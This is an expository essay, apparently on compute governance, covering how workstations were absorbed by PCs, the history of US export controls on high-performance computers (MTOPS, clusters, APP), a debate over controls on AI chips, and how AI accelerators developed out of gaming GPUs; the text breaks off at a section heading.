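A processor takes years to develop, so a company has to commit to one long before it knows how many people will want it. Three years after HP committed to the architecture later called Itanium, the first chip, Merced, was still two years from its planned release. Microprocessor Report nonetheless expected Merced to compete with the fastest RISC chips in integer and floating-point work, and HP to leave the RISC business within two or three years of the chip's arrival. By June 1998 the planned release had slipped to 2000. Merced went on sale in 2001 and was a disappointment.

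By then many companies had already acted on the forecast. The FTC noted in its complaint that computer makers and software vendors had promised to build machines and write programs for Merced nearly two years before anyone could buy it. It gave this as an example of network effects, its term for the kind of circle Bell had described. An established supplier can therefore win support for a chip that doesn't exist yet more easily than a newcomer can for one that works. SGI cancelled its most ambitious MIPS designs in 1998 because it planned to move to Merced, which gave its customers a good reason to plan to leave too.

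Expectations about Merced probably brought forward the end of MIPS, Alpha and PA-RISC workstations by several years, but they are less likely to have decided the outcome. Sun kept SPARC as its main architecture and continued to sell SPARC workstations until 2008, yet it still lost the desktop. The difference in volume also existed before anyone had heard of Merced.

### Many PC makers, few suppliers

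The merger of workstations and PCs gave customers more choice of computer makers but less choice of processor. An engineer in 2000 could buy similar machines from Dell, Compaq, HP, IBM and many smaller companies, and could switch brands without replacing the software. At the start of the 1990s, five workstation makers each had their own processor. A decade later most buyers got an Intel chip, or occasionally a compatible one from AMD. The FTC cited Intel's own market studies, which put the company's share of worldwide general-purpose processor sales at about 80 per cent by value in each of the previous five years.

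Operating systems were much the same. Microsoft supplied more than 95 per cent of those sold for Intel-compatible PCs. In the US government's case against Microsoft, the District Court for the District of Columbia found in its *Findings of Fact* that few customers could switch without substantial cost. A PC owner would have needed a new computer, peripherals and programs, and time to learn them, all to avoid a product that made up a very small part of a PC's price.

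New competitors faced high barriers. A modern chip factory cost about $1.6 billion, according to the FTC, and took four to five years to begin shipping products. Competitors could instead hire another company's factory, but Mashey recalls that TSMC, which opened in 1987, took a long time to become a good option for the fastest processors.

Low production costs did not always mean low prices either. In 1992 Intel charged $125 for a 386 processor that Tredennick thought cost less than $10 to make. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden observe in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* that Intel and Microsoft took most of the computer industry's profits after IBM chose them as suppliers for its PC. Dell and its rivals sold a commodity, but Intel and Microsoft, their main suppliers, did not have to compete in the same way.

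The FTC accused Intel of abusing this position. Intergraph, which made graphics workstations, stopped developing its own Clipper processor in 1993, and by 1996 all the computers it sold used Intel chips. According to the complaint, Intel then demanded free use of Intergraph's processor patents. When Intergraph refused, Intel withheld technical information that other customers received, demanded the return of prototype chips and did not warn Intergraph about a known bug, so Intergraph had to redesign a circuit board. The FTC said Intel treated Digital and Compaq similarly, although Compaq bought more than $2 billion worth of Intel processors in 1997.

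Intel said it was entitled to protect its intellectual property from companies that attacked its business with patent claims. In April 1998 a court ordered Intel to resume supplying Intergraph with information, but an appeals court later cancelled the order. The FTC case never produced a verdict on the facts. According to the Commission's summary, *In the Matter of Intel Corporation*, an August 1999 consent order ended the case and barred Intel from withholding certain information to obtain patent licences, though Intel could still withhold it for legitimate business reasons.

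Processor supply became more concentrated as the machines became more ordinary, which matters for compute governance. A government that wanted to influence the design of workstation processors would have had to deal with at least five companies in 1992 but little more than two by 2005. By then, any design change it secured would also have affected nearly every office and many homes.

### Supercomputers and Lisp machines

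The supercomputers that Cray and others built in the 1970s and 1980s were vector machines. Their processors applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suited weather forecasting and physics, and used fast circuits that were hot and expensive. In 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued in a talk entitled "Attack of the Killer Micros" that mass-produced microprocessors would displace these machines.

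Bell's figures from 1993 show why. On simple work that a vector processor could not speed up, a good microprocessor ran at a third to a half of a supercomputer's speed, for a tenth of the cost per operation or less. For highly parallel work, builders could link many microprocessors together. The world market for traditional supercomputers was flat at about $2 billion a year. If 15 per cent of that went to research and development, the whole industry had $300 million a year to spend, of which Cray Research alone was spending about $150 million. The builders of microprocessor machines could use chips whose development PC and workstation buyers had already paid for.

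In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA built a cluster called Beowulf from 16 PCs with Intel 486 processors, connected by ordinary Ethernet and running Linux. Universities soon built many similar clusters, which also created a new problem for export officials. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to pass a trillion floating-point operations per second. It used more than 7,000 of the same Pentium Pro processors that were displacing low-end workstations, though its builders connected them with a specially designed network.

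To use clusters of microprocessors, programmers had to divide their work into pieces and manage the messages between processors. Tasks that needed constant communication ran poorly on cheap clusters. Vector machines could still be faster. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine from NEC, took first place in the world supercomputer ranking with nearly five times the speed of the runner-up, and it stayed there for more than two years. But few customers could afford such a machine, and supercomputing as a whole moved to microprocessors.

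Lisp machines disappeared more thoroughly than workstations. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed them in the 1970s to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research, and Symbolics became the best-known manufacturer. In Lisp, it is often unclear until a program runs whether a piece of data is a whole number, a list or something else. The machine's hardware checked this while performing the calculation, so the check added little time. According to De Programmatica Ipsum's *The Untimely Demise Of Workstations*, a survey of companies that sold computers for one profession, anyone working in AI in the 1980s needed a Symbolics machine.

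Few people were working in AI, and the manufacturers sold only several thousand Lisp machines in total. General-purpose workstations from Sun and others improved faster, and programmers wrote Lisp compilers that performed many of the checks efficiently in software. By the late 1980s an ordinary workstation was the better buy for most Lisp users. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. PCs later displaced workstations for much the same reason.

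### Why mainframes survived

IBM still sells mainframes, the large central computers of banks, airlines and governments, and it introduced a new model, the z17, in 2025. Yet Bell described mainframes as essentially obsolete in 1993. A mainframe with six or eight processors was no faster per processor than a good microprocessor, and it cost far more. Mainframes should therefore have disappeared before workstations, by the same reasoning that explains why workstations did.

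Bell had noticed that the process would be slower for million-dollar mainframes, which were harder to replace than minicomputers because they held their owners' programs and data. A bank might have decades of accounting programs that depended on the details of IBM's system, and an error in moving them could cost more than many years of hardware. The bank had written its own software and would have to pay to convert it, whereas an engineer who bought a commercial design program could leave the conversion to its publisher. Mashey cites IBM's mainframes as the standing example of switching costs high enough to let a company charge high margins and subsidise low-volume processors.

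IBM also changed the technology in its mainframes. Around 1992, some of its engineers invited Mashey to a largely internal conference to show a working 100-MHz MIPS chip to colleagues who still believed in the older, water-cooled circuits. Opinion within the company was so divided that they wanted an outsider to do it. From the mid-1990s, IBM built its mainframes around single-chip processors that used the same kind of circuits and manufacturing methods as ordinary microprocessors. It kept its own design, and customers stayed because of the software.

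### Bitcoin mining went the other way

Bitcoin mining moved from ordinary PCs to machines that can do nothing else. Miners compete to find a number that, when combined with a list of transactions and run twice through a function called SHA-256, gives a result below a set limit. They can find it only by trial and error. Miners used CPUs in 2009 and moved to graphics cards in 2010, because a graphics card can try many numbers at once. Some switched to reprogrammable chips in 2011. The first dedicated chips arrived in early 2013, and mining on a graphics card soon cost more in electricity than it earned.

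One of the first dedicated Bitcoin-mining machines, the Avalon, made over 60 billion attempts a second, nearly a hundred times as many as a fast graphics card. Its chips came from a manufacturing process about ten years old, which kept the design cheap. The calculation never changed, so the designers could leave out everything that a general-purpose processor needs to run different programs. Miners also had a strong reason to keep upgrading, because the network adjusts the difficulty to keep the total reward about the same, and whoever has the most efficient chips takes income from everyone else. No level of performance was good enough if other miners had better machines.

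By contrast, until the cryptocurrency Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, its miners had to read constantly from random places in a dataset of several gigabytes. Memory speed limited them more than calculation did, and graphics cards (GPUs) already had fast memory. Manufacturers introduced dedicated Ethereum machines in 2018, but these offered a much smaller advantage, and most miners kept using GPUs. The two tasks had the same commercial purpose but led to different hardware because the calculations were different.

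### Theories of specialisation and their limits

Bell's law of computer classes, first formulated in 1972, is that a new, cheaper class appears about every ten years. Manufacturers can use better chips to offer more performance at the same price or the same performance at a lower price, and the second choice creates the new class. The new class often takes over the work of the one above it. The law describes minicomputers, PCs and smartphones well. Bell treated the largest supercomputers separately, because their buyers accept rising prices to get the highest possible speed. The law is therefore a weaker guide to expensive machines whose prices keep rising. Bitcoin mining also contradicts Bell's further rule that the general-purpose computer always wins.

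Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer and executive at Hitachi, proposed in 1987 that the chip industry swings back and forth between standard and custom products about every ten years. Standard chips are cheap and quick to use, but they make it hard for manufacturers to distinguish their products. Custom chips solve that problem until their design costs become a burden and a new standard part replaces them. Workstations went through one such swing. In the 1980s, the same family of Motorola processors powered Sun's workstations, the Atari ST home computer and Sega's games console, according to De Programmatica Ipsum. Workstation makers then moved to their own RISC chips, and finally to Intel's.

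Makimoto's wave is a helpful reminder that classes of hardware can separate after they have merged, but it is a weak forecast. At any time some parts of the industry are moving towards standard chips and others away from them, so an observer can usually find examples that fit the expected phase. The ten-year rhythm has no firm explanation, and the theory doesn't predict which products will shift between standard and custom chips.

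Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth offer a more testable account in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). A buyer can pay for the design of a specialised chip or keep buying general-purpose ones, which improve every year without any effort on the buyer's part. The choice depends on how much faster the specialised chip is, how many the buyer needs and how quickly the general-purpose chips improve. These are their estimates of the number of chips at which specialisation begins to pay:

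| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | General-purpose chips improve 48% a year | General-purpose chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 83,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | about 81,000 |

The higher rate applied in the early 2000s and the lower one from 2008 to 2013. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed cost of designing a chip, which has risen steeply for the most advanced chips. Whatever that cost, when ordinary chips improve more slowly, a specialised chip stays ahead for longer and has more time to repay its cost.

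Bell put the advantage of RISC over older designs at two to three times and the progress of microprocessors at 60 per cent a year. At that rate, an ordinary chip closes a threefold gap in 2.3 years, so a RISC workstation maker had to keep paying for new designs to hold its position. A hundredfold advantage, like that of the first Bitcoin machines, would have lasted almost ten years. If microprocessors had improved by 8 per cent a year instead, the threefold lead would have lasted about 14 years.

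Thompson and Spanuth also write that specialised chips most help work that consists of many parallel calculations, follows a stable and regular pattern, needs little memory access per calculation and can tolerate less precise numbers. Bitcoin mining meets nearly all of these conditions, but Ethereum mining needs too much memory access. Lisp programs were irregular, so specialised hardware never gained a large enough lead to make up for its tiny sales. Vector supercomputers had suitable work and lasted longest where the fit was best, but they had too few customers to finance a separate line of processors that kept up with the 1990s rate of progress.

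By this standard, the workstation's processor was hardly specialised. SPARC, MIPS and Alpha chips could run any kind of program, from a compiler to a spreadsheet, and designers had tuned them for speed without tailoring them to one calculation. They competed with Intel's processors, which were also general-purpose and sold about a hundred times as many units. Mainframes were not specialised in this sense either, and they survived because their customers could not easily switch to other machines.

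Thompson and Spanuth expect the process that favoured Intel to run in reverse. For decades, better general-purpose processors attracted more buyers, whose purchases funded further improvement. As users with suitable work move to specialised chips, fewer remain to share the cost of designing the next general-purpose processor. General-purpose processors then improve more slowly, which leads more users to switch. Those with irregular programs or small budgets have to stay with the general-purpose processors. The theory assumes that a specialised task stays the same long enough to recover the cost of designing a chip for it, and a change of algorithm could make that chip useless. The theory also does not predict how many companies will supply either kind of chip.

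## What happened to export controls on powerful computers?

While PCs were taking over the workstation market, the US government was trying to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programmes. This had been fairly simple in the 1980s. The world had few supercomputers, American companies made nearly all of them, and Japan, the other main producer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with the United States. Then manufacturers began to build fast machines from ordinary microprocessors. Officials repeatedly had to decide whether computers that had recently needed an export licence were still worth controlling, and usually decided they weren't.

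### Licences, tiers and MTOPS

An exporter needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell a computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From January 1996, the limit depended on the computer's destination.

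| Tier | Countries | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Most of Latin America and Africa, parts of Asia and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and about 45 others | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Virtual embargo |

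A law of November 1997 also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of the departments reviewing the notice objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 such computers for Tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China, and only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence. These figures come from *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress.

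Officials also had trouble tracking the machines after they were sold. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and an unlicensed Sun machine was found at a Chinese military research institute. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 inspections outstanding in China, where the government decided when inspectors could visit.

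The official name for a computer's MTOPS rating was composite theoretical performance (CTP). The regulations began with each arithmetic unit in the machine. If a unit can complete *R* million operations per second on numbers *WL* bits long, its theoretical performance is

*TP* = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96)

The term in brackets adjusts for word length. An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, one on 32-bit numbers counts as two-thirds, and one on 16-bit numbers counts as half. For units that share a memory, the formula counts the first in full and the others at three-quarters, because they can't all work at full speed together:

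*CTP* = *TP*₁ + 0.75 × (*TP*₂ + *TP*₃ + … + *TP*ₙ)

Intel's 550-MHz Pentium III Xeon, a server processor of 1999, has an adder and a multiplier, each of which can complete two 32-bit operations per clock cycle, or 1,100 million a second. Each unit therefore has a *TP* of 1,100 × 2/3, or about 733, and the processor is rated at 733 + 0.75 × 733, or 1,283 MTOPS. Each additional processor adds 0.75 times the two units' combined *TP* of 1,467, or 1,100, so an eight-processor server is rated at 1,283 + 7 × 1,100, or 8,983 MTOPS. GAO's table of manufacturers' estimates gives the same ratings for one and eight processors. A server with eight standard Intel processors was thus well above the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

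The formula did not account for how fast data reached the processor from memory or from other processors. Participants at a government and industry meeting in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

### Raising the limit

These were the limits for Tier 3 countries, in MTOPS. Several changes took effect some months after the date shown.

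| Date | Military users | Civilian users |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the limit over eight years, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS. The limit therefore doubled about every ten months, though the early increases also reflected the end of the Cold War. Measured from the civilian limit of January 1996, the rise was 27-fold in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. That was still faster than chips were improving, since at Bell's figure of 60 per cent a year for microprocessors, a processor would have become about 17 times faster in the same period.

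The government said that technology had overtaken the rules. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, cited the "extraordinarily rapid rate of technological change in the computer industry". By October 1999 a single Motorola G4, the processor in Apple's new desktop computers, was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, above the existing limit for military users in Tier 3. By 2004 most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000, so Chinese offices would have needed American licences for their PCs if the 1996 limits had stayed in force.

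Officials set the limits slightly above the performance of the machines that manufacturers expected to sell in large numbers. The limits of July 1999 were 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS. Intel expected servers with four and eight of its next Pentium IIIs, due in mid-2000, to reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS. The limit of August 2000 was 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected eight-processor machines to reach 26,000 early the next year. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) testified for GAO that the government had relaxed the rules based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, without waiting for actual sales.

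After August 2000, officials also based the limits on a larger machine. The January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS was equivalent to 32 Pentium IIIs, as Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch told reporters in the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001). The January 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS corresponded to a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Between August 2000 and January 2002, the rating per processor less than doubled, from about 3,250 to 5,900 MTOPS, while the number of processors rose from eight to 32. Most of the nearly sevenfold increase in the limit therefore came from the expectation that much larger servers would soon be common.

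### Which computers can a government control?

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned two Stanford University studies that provided much of the analysis behind these decisions. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart wrote the first, *Building on the Basics*, in 1995, and Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer wrote the second in 1998. They argued that a performance limit made sense only if it was above the performance of machines too cheap, numerous and easy to resell or assemble for any government to track. There also had to be an important military task that required a computer faster than the limit. As commodity hardware improves, the performance of these untrackable machines rises. If it exceeds what every important task requires, the controls no longer serve any purpose.

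The 1995 study concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls but did not recommend abandoning controls. According to Johnson, it identified research and weapons development work at 20,000 MTOPS and above that was important enough to justify strict control. The government raised the civilian limit for Tier 3 to 20,000 MTOPS in February 2000 and raised it again six months later. The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines above 20,000.

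Such lists show what engineers used, which is not always what they needed. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite an often repeated account that designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. The Stanford researchers also asked US security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes, but received few answers.

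The 1998 study also found that American companies and their partners dominated the world market for mid-range and high-end computers, and that foreign competition, except from Japan, had little effect on whether the machines could be controlled. Even with such concentrated supply, the United States lost control because its own companies sold so many processors and servers, through so many dealers, that a determined buyer could get them despite the controls.

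### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

A limit on single computers does little if a buyer can link several smaller ones. By the late 1990s, commodity clusters were taking over much of supercomputers' work. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) concluded that the export control system was ineffective for this reason. Users had combined readily available, uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that had just taken effect. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported that figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed it. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

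Livermore estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and that commodity clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. If that ratio holds for two systems with the same rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster performed at best like a purpose-built machine rated at about 23,000 MTOPS, below the new limit of 28,000. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines is inaccurate because it leaves out the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results.

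Running a cluster was also harder than building one. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that a manufacturer's software normally scheduled hundreds of separate jobs and moved their data around, while people running a home-made cluster had to do this by hand. Livermore thought the extra labour would be much less of a problem in India and China, where skilled workers were plentiful and cheap. Some programs could not be divided among many machines, and others, such as battlefield programs, needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them.

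GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing or improving the controls. Officials could count processors, but the industry did not agree on what a processor was. They could restrict the switches and cards that link computers, but companies all over the world made them cheaply. They could fit exported machines with monitoring devices, but owners might tamper with the devices, which in any case could not reveal what a computer was used for. A Defense Department official suggested looking for machines with an unusually fast path between processor and memory. This would have singled out traditional supercomputers, which sold about 300 a year. Of the 12 ideas, this one came closest to identifying a class of machine still distinct from ordinary computers.

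### The White House gives up on hardware

A month after GAO's report, and ten days before the Clinton administration left office, the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) announced that a review had found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware". It called the networking of large clusters the most important challenge. The administration said it would prefer to remove most hardware controls, including those on Tier 3 countries, but the 1997 law required it to keep an MTOPS limit for that tier. It therefore merged Tiers 1 and 2, ended licensing for both and asked Congress to repeal the relevant parts of the law.

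The government set the new Tier 3 limit at 85,000 MTOPS, the performance the Defense Department thought relatively unskilled people could easily achieve by networking uncontrolled computers. Deputy Secretary of Defense Rudy de Leon told reporters that the government would concentrate instead on software for purposes such as nuclear weapons design. A journalist objected that software crosses borders more easily than computers do. The officials answered that they meant large, specialised programs built on classified data, which the government already controlled. The policy therefore mostly promised better protection for things that were already secret, which made it a weaker substitute for hardware controls than it sounded.

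GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the administration had not adequately justified the new limit, because it had not examined all the military uses of the newly released machines or their effect on national security. Congress did not repeal the law. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

### The missing servers of 2002

President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The White House's *Changes to U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls* (2002) presented this as part of a reform to avoid ineffective controls and focus on "truly sensitive goods and technologies". The report to Congress justifying the change predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available early that year and named ten companies as producers.

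GAO contacted all ten and found that in May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because there was little demand or software for such powerful machines. A market research firm had found no shipments in the first quarter. Export officials had relied on the same mistaken Itanium forecasts that led computer makers to abandon their own processors.

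The Defense Department officials responsible for the report said the forecast came from company representatives, who told them that these servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would win the business if the limit stayed the same. Commerce Department officials confirmed that a letter from an industry coalition, co-chaired by a Unisys executive, had prompted the change. The department did no formal study of foreign availability, and its senior officials told GAO that it lacked the resources for one.

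American companies had not lost many sales because of the old limit either. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no machines of this kind to China, Russia or India that year.

The computers newly released from control had considerable military value. Machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. An Energy Department report of April 2001 had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Officials told GAO that they had based the limit on what the market offered and what they thought they could control, not on military applications, so they were applying only the first of the Stanford conditions.

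In defending its decision, the Commerce Department conceded that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but argued that buyers would be able to get the same computing power from mass-produced Itanium chips and easily available clustering equipment. If that was right, the number of companies selling 32-processor servers hardly mattered.

### Could a cluster replace a supercomputer?

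US officials disagreed about how much computing power countries of concern could get from clusters. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone machines from American manufacturers, and did not justify decontrolling every class of powerful computer. The department's offices for science and for technology security policy thought that countries of concern could already build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration disagreed because they believed those countries still faced serious obstacles.

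The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms of the 2002 decision but still thought the decision was correct. It argued that weapons designers did not need instant results, so they could do most of their work on uncontrolled computers, even if it took slightly longer. Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving from central machines to clusters of ordinary workstations. The department considered clusters "functionally equivalent" for the vast majority of applications, and believed that some of the countries subject to the controls were among the best at writing the software.

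GAO replied that clusters were still slower and took more effort to use, and that the new limit let users avoid both problems by buying a finished machine. Commerce pointed out, with some justification, that GAO had itself cited clusters as evidence that the controls were ineffective less than two years earlier. But GAO's two positions are compatible, because a control that fails to prevent a country from doing something can still make it slower and more expensive.

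Most of the disagreement was therefore about which tasks mattered and how much a delay was worth. The State Department had the stronger argument on weapons design, where engineers can wait for a result and the American laboratories had already shown that clusters worked. The October 2001 analysis was more convincing about programs that can't be divided or that need an immediate answer. But no agency had assessed how much of the military danger came from those programs, although GAO had been asking for such an assessment since 1998.

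### A new measure

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 30 countries coordinate export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS. The United States adopted the new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had come to overstate systems built from commodity processors relative to true vector supercomputers. The new formula is

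*APP* = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of floating-point operations per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all other processors, because vector machines usually came closer to their theoretical speed on real programs.

The rules for adding up processors made an even bigger difference. If standard connections such as Ethernet or InfiniBand linked the computers in a cluster, the exporter counted only the fastest computer. If the manufacturer had used its own high-performance network, the exporter had to count every processor. In one of the guide's examples, each computer in an Ethernet cluster has four AMD Opteron processors, and the cluster is rated 0.00624 however many computers it contains. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed is rated about 1.6. An Ethernet cluster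 with 1,024 of these processors would have the same theoretical speed as the Cray but a rating 256 times lower.

The government had in effect stopped trying to control commodity clusters, but it kept controls on machines with special processors or networks, which were still recognisably different from ordinary ones. Adjusted peak performance (APP) was of little use for AI because a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has a rating of zero. Current US chip controls use total processing performance instead.

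### Does this history condemn controls on AI chips?

James Lewis, a technology policy analyst and former US official, argues that the earlier controls on computers are a guide to how controls on AI chips will turn out. His essay *H200*, named after an Nvidia accelerator whose sale to China was under debate, lists the MTOPS limits alongside failed controls on satellites, encryption, machine tools and drones. He says that buyers got round the limits by combining uncontrolled chips, that steady progress made each new limit obsolete, and that the restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects controls on AI chips to strengthen China's AI and chip industries too, and recommends that the United States try to capture the market instead. He accepts that export controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but doubts that the effect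 is large enough to justify the damage to American companies.

The history best supports his second point, that a fixed performance limit becomes obsolete unless officials constantly revise it. The other two points are weaker than they appear.

Buyers could build clusters because the rules of the 1990s applied mainly to complete computers and left most parts uncontrolled. In May 2000 companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian customers in China without a licence, and in 2003 the government freed nearly all general-purpose processors for civilian use in China. It had little choice, since the same processors went into office PCs. A control on AI accelerators applies to the part itself, and few people outside data centres need accelerators. Anyone evading the control has to combine less capable chips, so its success depends on how much performance is lost by combining them.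 Livermore estimated that the clusters of 2000 lost about two-thirds, but the loss may be different for AI.

The MTOPS limits also probably did little to create a Chinese chip industry, because they rarely stopped a sale. China received approval for almost 2,000 powerful computers in less than two years, and the limits kept rising. The 2002 increase came before the machines that were supposed to make it necessary. The record is therefore better evidence of what happened when a government kept relaxing a control, often on the advice of the companies it was regulating, than of what would have happened if it had held firm.

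Lewis's worry about Chinese suppliers remains, and this reply makes it more serious in one respect. If accelerators stay distinct enough for the United States to withhold them effectively, China has a much stronger reason to develop its own than it had under the MTOPS limits.

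## How did AI chips grow out of gaming cards and then separate from them?

AI accelerators started out as gaming cards and have since become more distinct from them, whereas workstations began as a separate class of machine and ended as PCs. In 2012 researchers used two gaming cards to train the neural network that set off the current boom, and Nvidia's data-centre products at the time used the same chips as those cards. By late 2026 Nvidia's leading AI chip had nine times as much memory as its best gaming card, and most customers bought it in racks of 72.

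### Graphics chips that could run other programs

To draw a 3D scene, a computer repeats the same few calculations for millions of pixels, and the result for one pixel rarely depends on its neighbours. Graphics chips therefore contain many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. The PC graphics chips that displaced SGI's hardware in the late 1990s could perform only the operations their designers had built in. From 2001, programmers could write their own short programs for some stages of the drawing, and a few scientists began using them for physics and statistics. They had to encode their data as images and express their calculations as drawing commands.

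In November 2006 Nvidia introduced the GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card with 128 arithmetic units that could all run general programs. It also announced CUDA, a system for programming the card in a version of C. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one small piece of work, such as computing one entry of a matrix, and the GPU runs thousands of copies on different data. CUDA worked on ordinary gaming cards, so students could learn it on a home PC.

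Neural networks suited this hardware well. In a simple layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 17 million multiplications for each example, and about as many additions. No output depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once. To process many examples together, the GPU multiplies two large matrices. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford University trained networks on a GPU up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core CPU.

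### Two gaming cards in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained the network now called AlexNet on two GeForce GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each when they launched in 2010. The network had 60 million parameters, and training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days. Their entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition combined several such networks. Its top five guesses omitted the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

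Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network they wanted, so they put half the network on each card. They let the two halves exchange results only at certain layers, to limit traffic between the cards. The cards could read and write each other's memory without passing data through the PC's main memory.

Nvidia already sold a more expensive line, Tesla, for scientific computing. Its M2090 used the same chip as the GTX 580 but came with more memory, error correction and faster 64-bit arithmetic. Buyers paid several times as much for these extras, but the Toronto group did not need them.

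### Faster memory and faster links

Nvidia's P100, announced in April 2016, addressed both of AlexNet's limits. It used a chip that never appeared in a GeForce card. On a gaming card, separate memory chips sit around the GPU on a circuit board, which has room for a few hundred data wires. The P100 used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), connected to the processor through a thin slice of silicon with 4,096 data wires. The card had 16 gigabytes of memory and could read about 720 gigabytes a second. The GeForce GTX 1080, which Nvidia announced a month later, had 8 gigabytes and could read 320 gigabytes a second.

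The P100 also introduced NVLink, Nvidia's own interconnect. Until then GPUs in a server had communicated through PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards in PCs. NVLink carried 160 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, about five times as much as PCI Express. Nvidia sold eight linked P100s in a server called the DGX-1 for $129,000.

Developers needed these links because they train large networks by dividing the work among many chips. The chips must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step if each processes different examples, and must exchange results within every step if each holds part of the network. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed therefore does little to speed up training unless the links improve too.

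### Circuits for multiplying matrices

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations but involves only 2*n*² input numbers, so each number is used in *n* multiplications. An ordinary processor uses much of its time and energy fetching the same numbers repeatedly and decoding and scheduling instructions. A matrix unit is a circuit that fetches a block of numbers once and uses each one many times.

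Google took this idea further than Nvidia did at the time. Its first TPU, in use from 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that passed numbers from one to the next. It could run trained networks but not train them. Jouppi and colleagues (2017) reported that it ran them on average 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs Google was then using. The second TPU, announced in 2017, added high-bandwidth memory and could also train networks.

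Nvidia put matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, into its V100 the same year. According to Nvidia, they multiply small matrices in a single instruction, where older GPU units handled one element at a time. The V100 reached about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, six times as many as the P100.

Matrix units separated accelerators from gaming cards only briefly. Nvidia added them to its GeForce cards in 2018, mainly so that a small neural network could sharpen images in games. Game players now buy matrix units even if they have no interest in AI.

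### Shorter numbers

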